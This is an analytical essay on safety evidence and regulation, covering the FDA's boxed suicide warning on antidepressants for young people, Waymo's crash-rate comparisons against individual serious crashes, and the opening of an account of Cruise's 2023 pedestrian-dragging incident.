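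The companies had recorded suicidal events inconsistently. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that the FDA therefore commissioned suicide experts at Columbia University, who did not know which patients had taken a drug, to reclassify the reports under one scheme. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* gives the pooled results of 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine drugs, which lasted up to four months and included more than 4,400 patients. No patient died by suicide, but about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% on placebo, or one extra case for every 50 patients treated.

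The absence of suicides in the trials is only weak evidence that the drugs are safe. If half the patients took a drug, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only a suicide risk above about 1.4 per 1,000 during a trial. Roughly 1 in 10,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 dies by suicide in a year, so the drugs could have doubled or halved the number of suicides and the trials would probably have missed it. Observational studies disagree. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, finds no increase in completed suicide among the young, while Spielmans and colleagues point to case-control studies that found one. Both results are hard to interpret because doctors tend to prescribe to the patients they worry about most.

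Even a randomised trial can fail to show a risk if researchers attribute events to the wrong group. In a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents, 10 of the 109 on fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo. In a later paper, the same team put the placebo group's total at 12, but Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of those 12 patients were taking an antidepressant by the time of the event.

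The FDA took the pooled results to its advisers at a public meeting in September 2004. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, recall that the committee, which Goodman chaired, heard public testimony from many viewpoints as well as the data. The advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on all antidepressants (*How the evidence tipped SSRIs' risk-benefit balance*, 2004), and the agency followed their advice a month later. From the start, some people worried about the warning's effect on treatment. The Sun Journal (2004) quoted the FDA's acting head as saying that youth suicides had fallen by 25% in a decade, during which prescriptions to the young had grown quickly. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American patients' group, objected in *FDA Announcement on Black Box Warning Label for Antidepressants Used With Children* (2004) that the box left out the danger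 of untreated depression.

The FDA's advisers acted on statistically significant data, although Khan and colleagues, who want the agency to remove the box, say otherwise. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 2.98. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad all used to work for the FDA, and two of them contributed to the research behind the warning, but anyone can check the interval. Khan's side answers, in a rejoinder published by the Cato Institute, that the results for most of the individual drugs were not significant. With only a few hundred patients per drug, we would expect that even if every drug carried the same risk.

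The agency went beyond its evidence when it put the warning on 32 products after pooling trials of nine drugs. But it had approved only fluoxetine for depression in children. For the other drugs, it had not accepted evidence of a benefit that could outweigh even a small risk.

In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25. Stone and colleagues describe the analysis behind this decision, which covered 372 trials with 99,231 adults and found that the risk fell steadily with age. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports five extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients aged 18 to 24, no clear difference among those aged 25 to 64, and six fewer cases per 1,000 among those aged 65 and over. The number of suicides again showed no clear trend.

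A warning is a much milder step than suspending a drug, as happened with natalizumab. The boxed warning told doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch new patients closely. If a 16-year-old feels worse ten days after starting treatment, a doctor who has never heard of this reaction may decide the dose is too low and raise it. Stone and colleagues say the box exists to prevent this mistake, which is a good reason to have one. The box also made suicidal behaviour in a young patient an expected event under the American reporting rule.

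### Less treatment, and no sign of more monitoring

There is good evidence that treatment fell after the warning. New diagnoses of depression in children had been rising for years, but The Hospitalist reports that primary care doctors then diagnosed 44% fewer cases. The broadest review, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), found 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Such studies usually project the trend from the years before a warning and compare it with what happened. According to The Hospitalist's account of the review, visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%.

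Relative figures like these make the change sound larger than it was. In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) estimated a 31% fall in antidepressant use among adolescents in the second year after the warnings. Because few adolescents took antidepressants before the warnings, this amounted to about 700 fewer users per 100,000 adolescents. The fall was also temporary. Stone and colleagues estimated that youth prescribing had fallen 20% by the end of 2007 and returned to its 2004 level in 2011. Between 2016 and 2022, prescriptions for patients aged 12 to 17 grew by 43%.

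It is less certain whether the boxed warning itself caused the fall in prescribing. Stone and colleagues note that prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, though the warning did not cover most of those groups. Popular brands were losing their patents, and manufacturers cut promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. The documentaries, lawsuits and news stories had also come before the warning. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that antidepressant use in the Netherlands and Britain changed during periods of intense coverage and then resumed its upward trend.

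Still, a cut in marketing explains the shortfall in prescriptions better than the shortfall in diagnoses. Khan and colleagues attribute the latter to fear of lawsuits, since doctors who don't record depression avoid having to defend a decision about the drug. This is plausible, but their rejoinder supports it mainly with anecdotes.

The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but there is little sign that they did. Only one of the 11 studies in the review measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. Doctors monitored fewer than 5% of young patients as the FDA had advised, according to KVIA, an American television station. The reviewers urge caution about drawing a conclusion from one study, HMP Global Learning Network reports. But monitoring was the safeguard that was supposed to make the remaining risk acceptable, and in twenty years hardly anyone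 checked whether doctors were doing it.

### The dispute over attempts and deaths

In 2007, Robert Gibbons and colleagues made the first prominent claim that the warning had caused deaths, citing a fall in prescriptions to adolescents and a rise in youth suicides. Stone and colleagues point out that suicides rose in 2004, before prescriptions fell in 2005.

A more careful study, by Lu and colleagues in the *BMJ* in 2014, used insurance claims from 11 American health plans between 2000 and 2010. The claims did not reliably record intent, so the researchers counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts. In the second year after the warnings, these poisonings were 22% above the projected trend among adolescents (about 2 extra cases per 100,000 people) and 34% above it among young adults (about 4 extra per 100,000). Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

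The psychiatrist Mark Olfson criticized the proxy in PsychiatryOnline (2014), objecting that most suicide attempts by young people do not involve such poisonings and that most such poisonings are not suicide attempts. According to Spielmans and colleagues, two researchers whose paper Lu's team had cited in support of the proxy also rejected it. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, gives more favorable figures: the proxy catches about 40% of attempts, and about 67% of the cases it counts are real attempts. If those figures are right, the missed attempts and the false positives partly cancel out, and 2 extra cases per 100,000 would correspond to about 3 extra attempts.

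Olfson's other, stronger objection is that accidental poisonings with stimulants had been increasing, which could have raised the count without any increase in suicide attempts. The researchers replied that in three of their health systems, between 62% and 80% of the adolescent cases were intentional. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the intentional share stayed the same from year to year.

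The study also could not measure any harm the warning prevented. If the trial result held in ordinary practice, 700 fewer adolescents on antidepressants would mean about 14 fewer cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, many of which would never have appeared in an insurance claim.

The 2024 review reaches a stronger conclusion, that marked increases in both poisonings and suicide deaths followed the loss of care. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the 2014 study and the review, so they were partly assessing their own research. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, replied that others had already debunked important studies in the review, including Lu's. Stone and colleagues reject the whole method, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the warning's effects from those of anything else that changed at the time. Their objection seems too sweeping for a sharp drop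 in diagnoses soon after the warning, but it is a serious problem for linking the warning to suicides a decade later.

Khan and colleagues nonetheless blame the warning for 2,365 excess deaths of children and 3,593 of young adults. Stone and colleagues answer with official death rates, some of which appear here relative to 2004:

| Year | Girls 10–14 | Girls 15–19 | Boys 10–14 | Boys 15–19 | Youth prescribing compared with 2004 |
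|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.92 | not stated |
| 2004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | same |
| 2007 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | about 20% lower |
| 2011 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.04 | about the same |
| 2018 | 2.15 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.40 | higher |
| 2024 | 2.42 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.07 | higher |

Stone and colleagues overstate their case by measuring from 2004, when girls' suicides had jumped. They report a 46% fall among girls aged 10 to 14 by 2007, but the fall from 2003 is about 5%. Even so, all four rates in the table were lower in 2007, when prescribing was about 20% down, than in 2003. By 2009, girls' rates were well above those of 1999 to 2003, though boys' rates were not, and prescribing was recovering but still below its 2004 level. The largest increase came after 2011, when more young people were taking antidepressants than before the warning.

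Khan's side replies that new labels take months or years to reach patients. But a delay that long can't explain a rise that sped up after prescribing had recovered. Both sides also cite Europe as support, where youth suicide has been stable or falling in most countries. Stone and colleagues stress that European labels are stricter, because they advise against any use of these drugs for depression in under-18s. The rejoinder stresses that European regulators left out the boxed warning. The two continents differ in so many other ways that the comparison gives neither side much support.

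The available data can neither confirm nor exclude a small rise in suicide attempts in the first years. The claim of thousands of deaths is much weaker. The rejoinder concedes that causation is hard to establish and proposes that the FDA remove the boxed warning and see what happens, which would produce another before-and-after comparison.

Better evidence would have required a plan, made before the warning went out, to count diagnoses, follow-up visits and suicide attempts, and perhaps to remind some clinics to monitor patients before reminding others. The health service with the AI telephone line would need a similar plan. If it suspended the system after the man's death, callers would go back to waiting two hours for a nurse, and a log of the AI's failures would not include anyone who died while waiting. When a company restricts a chatbot after a death, harms that result from the restriction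 can go unrecorded in the same way.

### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has kept the warning for young people. Its recent work on antidepressants has concerned pregnancy. BioPharma Dive reported that a July 2025 panel on that subject ended without consensus. That November, the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for new pregnancy warnings. In a letter the following May, the FDA (2026) said it had not yet resolved the issues.

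The FDA does sometimes withdraw a warning of this kind. In 2016 it removed one about psychiatric reactions from the box on bupropion, an antidepressant also used to help people stop smoking, after a large trial found no increase in serious reactions. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs* that in January 2026 the agency asked the makers of a class of weight-loss drugs to delete their warning about suicidal thoughts, again because it had found no increased risk. In both cases the FDA's view of the drug's risk had changed. Khan and colleagues are making a harder request, because they want the FDA to demote a warning for its effect on treatment even though trials did find the risk it describes.

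Britain has moved the other way. In October 2026 its drug regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning in antidepressant leaflets to direct patients to the information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It also expects manufacturers to supply a safety card with each box of medicine. Its chief safety officer said, "The aim is not to discourage use," which was not the FDA's aim in 2004 either. Another leaflet, for patients first discussing antidepressants with a doctor, is due in 2027. The MHRA therefore still has time to record how many young people doctors diagnose, treat and see again within a few weeks before that leaflet is introduced.

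## Waymo: serious crashes set against a published crash rate

Every few months, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, publishes how far its taxis have driven, how many crashes they have had, and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271 million miles, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than Waymo would expect from human drivers.

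That is a strong result, and independent researchers have found a similar reduction in injury crashes. But this number wasn't Waymo's reason for putting its cars on the road, and it doesn't show whether a car was going too fast past a school.

### How Waymo counts

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Waymo takes its crash data from these reports and counts only miles with no human driver in the car. Its main outcome categories are any reported injury, an airbag opening, and "serious injury or worse", which means that a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. The victim can be anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

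Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then weights that rate by where its own cars drive, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so comparing its cars with a national average would make them look too safe in Phoenix and too dangerous in San Francisco.

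The two crash rates also have to use the same unit. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the human rate per mile is nearly twice as high when it counts vehicles involved rather than crashes. Waymo counts vehicles involved, both for its own cars and for human drivers. Comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

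Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rate for serious crashes, so that comparison probably favours human drivers slightly.

The crash rate counts crashes regardless of who caused them. This is fair, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong, and it keeps Waymo from excluding a bad crash by blaming someone else. But a rise or fall in the rate may have little to do with how well the cars drive.

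### Three crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95% (94.8% before rounding). These figures imply about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. The rates for individual cities imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

A fourth crash would have lowered the estimated reduction only to about 93%, and ten crashes would have left it at 83%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the data are consistent with a true reduction of between 85% and 99%. The percentage would be the same whether the fourth crash broke a passenger's leg or killed a child, because the calculation counts each serious crash equally.

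The published reduction has been climbing, as the figures from Waymo for 2025 and from Waymo (2026) for the following March show:

| Data through | Million miles | Serious crashes at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The count of serious crashes stayed at three while Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles, which could have happened without the cars improving. At Waymo's earlier rate, the chance of no serious crash over that distance was about 17%, so luck is a reasonable explanation. Delayed police reports are another. If Waymo can't get a report by the time it publishes, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious category, so the most recent months may look better than they were.

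An earlier peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* used the same basic method and covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious crashes, which Waymo's *New Study* describes as significant but based on few events. The milder outcomes are better evidence because they are much more common, so no single crash could change the comparison much. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

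### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the places where Waymo operated, again excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, only about six would be expected over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

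Over that period, two fatal crashes involved a Waymo, one in San Francisco and one near Phoenix. If the cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 96% lower than the human rate to 20% higher. If Waymo had driven 400 million miles with three fatal crashes, the chance of three or fewer at the human rate would be about 2%, and most statisticians would accept that Waymo's rate was lower.

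The two deaths also raise a small doubt about the count of serious crashes. Among human drivers, roughly one serious crash in ten is fatal. If Waymo has counted both fatal crashes, they make up two of its three serious crashes. With so few events, that could easily be chance, but it would also happen if some crashes with serious, non-fatal injuries were missing from the count because their police reports were still pending.

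Simulation provides some evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, often by speeding or drinking, so the test would not find fatal mistakes that a driverless car might make but a human driver would not.

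### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues worked mainly from the same crash reports but handled almost every difficulty differently. Teoh and Kidd are at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside in a driveway, so the researchers read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They judged that only 22% of the crashes met this standard. On this measure, over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

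The second figure is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, which is reassuring, but the benchmarks differ greatly. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the weighting, because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to busy streets and the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. I trust the direction of the San Francisco result more than the size of the reduction. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds there. They found 3% more in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

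About half of the Waymos involved in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Fewer people can be hurt when a car is empty, so part of the drop in injuries is not due to better driving. That part still benefits the public, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit. Empty cars don't explain the drop in crashes where an airbag opens, because a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

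A more basic objection is that human drivers are a low standard, because some are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The average also covers every version of Waymo's software. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks before engineers noticed. At about 4 million miles a week, this would add about five crashes to the 183 and lower the published reduction by about half a percentage point. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the current data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Other companies don't publish their miles, so nobody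 can calculate their crash rates.

### Crashes that Waymo caused, and crashes it was merely in

None of the fatal crashes involving Waymos on record up to August 2026 appears to have started with a Waymo driving error. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light, killing someone in one of them. Highways News' *San Francisco* reports that an empty Waymo was among the cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car.

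The third death, in August 2026, falls outside Waymo's published data. According to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, a driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the collision pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. The Waymo stopped. Axios cites a report that the police found nobody at fault.

Further serious injuries occurred after the June cut-off. In July, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then crossed the centre line into a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which draws on Waymo's report to NHTSA. The Machine Record also lists a September crash in Los Angeles in which an SUV travelling against traffic hit a Waymo. In October, according to its summary of Waymo's account, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo.

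If police reports confirm a serious injury in each case, these three crashes would double Waymo's count to six. Its rate would have risen by more than half, with no sign that its cars were driving worse. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about another 15 serious-injury crashes by the end of October, so Waymo's rate would still be around 92% lower than theirs.

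Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines the driving itself, using Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone ran into it from another direction. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the remaining four, responsibility was mixed or unclear. This classification depends on Waymo's honesty in the reports, though a rear-end collision at a red light is hard to misdescribe.

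Waymo's clearest mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

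Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding crashes without contact makes statistical sense because police records also leave out cars that nobody hit. But it removes the kind of crash that a badly placed driverless car is likely to cause. Boing Boing (2025) notes that local reporters in Arizona found another example in Chandler.

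In Scottsdale that November, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo traveling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. A human driver might have run over it too, but would surely have moved the car when he screamed.

Some failures don't involve the driving. In *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an earlier Understanding AI review of 45 crashes, the crash most clearly attributable to the company happened when a front wheel came off in Austin, and the passenger had a minor injury.

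### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March. The speed limit was 25 mph at the point of impact and 15 mph about 40 feet earlier.

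Waymo said its software detected the girl immediately and slowed the car to under 6 mph before the collision, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car's quick reaction probably saved her from a much worse injury.

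But the comparison starts from the same situation, which presumably includes the same speed. It tests what the car did after the girl appeared and takes its approach for granted. A little arithmetic shows how much the approach mattered. With constant braking, a car that starts at speed *u* and brakes over a distance *d* has a remaining speed *v* given by

$$v^2 = u^2 - 2ad$$

where *a* is the rate of braking. The Waymo went from 17 to about 6 mph, so *2ad* was 17² − 6², or 253. Had it started at 15 mph, *u*² would have been only 225, and the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her.

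This estimate is rough because the published speeds are approximate, and at a lower speed the girl and the car would not have been in exactly the same places. But if the car had been going two miles an hour slower, it might have narrowly missed her. The attentive human driver in Waymo's model, starting at 15 mph, would still have hit her at about 11 or 12 mph.

It is less clear whether the car broke a speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that it was probably exceeding 15 mph moments earlier. It might instead have sped up gently after leaving the slower zone. Either way, an attentive driver might have stayed at 10 mph because children were about, a crossing guard was on duty and cars were double-parked. Driving 200 feet at 10 mph takes less than six seconds longer than at 17 mph.

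In *NHTSA's Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school (2026)*, the agency opened an investigation into this earlier stage of the drive, asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools and what this one did after the impact.

The published average is of little use for judging how Waymo's cars drive near schools. By June 2026, the cars had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. If they had also hit five more children outside schools, the reduction would still be 87%. The cars could therefore be better for pedestrians overall even if they approached schools too fast every morning.

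In Waymo's defense, many people speed through school zones. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the limit and that a faster car would have hurt the girl far more. This persuades me that the taxis should keep running, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't also slow down.

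### School buses, and a repair that may not have worked

Waymo's cars have also driven past school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. In December 2025 the company issued a recall, which for a driverless car can mean a software update. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said it had finished installing the fix by 17 November, and it reported no collisions in its recall filing.

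The school bus incidents continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January, eleven days before the Santa Monica collision. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix.

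When a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the crash rate improves slightly, because the car has added miles without a crash. But any safety argument for a taxi in an American city must include the claim that the car stops for school buses, and the incident disproves that claim. Such an incident is the same kind of evidence as the failed barriers in Denney and Pai's runway example, and it was available before any child was hurt. The incidents after the fix also contradict the claim that Waymo had repaired the fault.

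Specific kinds of bad driving prompted both an NHTSA investigation of Waymo and a later recall, while the company's overall crash rate stayed well below that of human drivers. NHTSA opened the investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and odd or possibly illegal driving, and closed it 14 months later, citing two recalls and its own analysis (Reuters, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

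### What Waymo accepts before it releases software

Waymo says that its crash comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement earlier, for each new version of the software, in a safety argument whose main claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from car engineering, where the international standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk, roughly, as one that is unacceptable by society's moral standards in the given context.

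To support the claim, Waymo groups the hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and checks the evidence before release. The criteria, published in a separate paper, cover the vehicle's design, how it drives and how the service is run. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the danger. This is a higher standard than the average driver in the crash comparison, and Waymo used this kind of model to defend the Santa Monica car. It then uses the crash data to check whether the process works.

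This sensible division of labour means that the 95% is not a limit Waymo promised to meet. A worse figure would not automatically show that the risk was unreasonable, and the risk could be unreasonable even with a better figure if a cheap change could have prevented a death.

The word "unreasonable" leaves too much to the judgment of whoever applies it, and here Waymo applies it to its own product. Waymo's data page does not give a crash rate at which the company would withdraw the cars, much as the FDA never specified a rate of brain infections at which it would withdraw natalizumab. It would help if Waymo published a few firm limits in advance, such as how often a car may pass a stopped school bus.

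Waymo also argues against waiting for perfection, citing a RAND study that compared releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, early release prevented more harm. That result holds only if the public tolerates the early crashes and companies keep improving the cars after release.

### Negligence, shifted risk and people who never agreed

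Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, argues that being safer than the average human driver is not enough, because a good average does not excuse a negligent act. A bus driver with thirty years of safe driving still gets a ticket for running a red light, and if she kills someone, a court will not offset the death against the passengers she delivered safely.

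People usually reply that the two judgements serve different purposes. The average helps a city decide whether to have driverless taxis at all, while judging the single act helps decide who pays and what needs fixing. This seems right, but anyone who accepts it has accepted most of Koopman's point. If Waymo's car was careless in Santa Monica, the company can't defend itself by citing the 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries. It has to change how the cars approach schools, though the taxis can keep running elsewhere while it does.

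Koopman also objects that an average can fall while the risk shifts to particular groups. Waymo has good evidence against this for the groups it counts. Cyclists were injured in 9 crashes, against 65 expected at the human rate, and motorcyclists in 8, against 43. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than among human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, so the true rate could have been 60% lower or almost four times as high. Neither source gives separate figures for children, wheelchair users or people near schools. The bus incidents suggest that children are the group to check first.

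His remaining objection is about consent. A patient on natalizumab signs a consent form and a passenger chooses to hail a Waymo, but the girl in Santa Monica did not choose the risk and got nothing from the trip. Her parents may never have ridden in a Waymo.

Defenders of driverless taxis can answer that nobody consents to human drivers either. If a driverless taxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, the bystander faces less risk, and it would be strange to require her permission for that. I think this answer works for the average pedestrian, provided the taxis replace human driving rather than add to it. It fails for anyone whose own risk has gone up. Since bystanders can't opt out, officials have to accept the risk for them, and they can do this properly only if they know how much risk different people face.

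### Will the public accept a death?

At a TechCrunch conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. She said she thought it would. Waymo will almost certainly face such a death if it keeps growing. But predicting that people will tolerate a death is different from arguing that the risk was acceptable, and investigators would need that argument to know what to check afterwards.

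The history so far gives little support for her forecast. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes reduced public confidence and shut down two companies' driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the second crash, involving Cruise in 2023, is covered in the next section. But neither company had a safety record close to Waymo's, so the public has never had to weigh a death against such a record.

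Surveys suggest that people want driverless cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. In a 2019 survey of 499 people, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe. Waymo exceeds this standard for injuries, with about a fifth to a sixth of the human rate. To meet it for deaths, Waymo would need at most one or two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had six. It had two, which is close to the standard, but two crashes are far too few to show that Waymo meets it.

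Survey answers may not predict how people react to a photograph of a child killed by a Waymo taxi, and officials would be under great pressure to stop the service. Waymo estimates that its taxis prevent about one serious crash every eight days. If that is right, and if people made the same trips with human drivers instead, a month's suspension would lead to about four more serious crashes. Suspending the service could still be the right decision if the death revealed a fault that might kill again within the month.

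## Cruise: a severe injury that a good crash rate did not cover

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, also had a published crash rate well below that of human drivers. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. A low crash rate allows for some collisions, such as the initial impact. But the software would probably have dragged a person again in the same situation, and Cruise's crash rate provided no evidence about that situation.

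### What the car detected and did

The fullest account is in a filing by Cruise (2024), which includes a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two documents and is much more critical of the company.

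The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | Predicts that she will cross its lane; keeps accelerating |
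| −4.8 | She is about to stop in front of the Nissan | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but checks only for conflicts with its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Continues at 17.6 mph and soon loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is lying just ahead | Registers something in the lane; brakes and steers right |
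| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| +1.8 | The car stops with her underneath | Starts to pull over a twentieth of a second later |
| +5.8 | The car is dragging her | Detects a mismatch in wheel rotation; begins to stop |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good | Stays where it is |

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. A driver needs at least 1.1 seconds to react and another 1.1 to brake, and she landed 0.78 seconds before the impact. The computer had a better chance, since Exponent calculates that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked at the moment she landed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in Exponent's summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, two seconds earlier. Koopman adds that the car more than doubled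 its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

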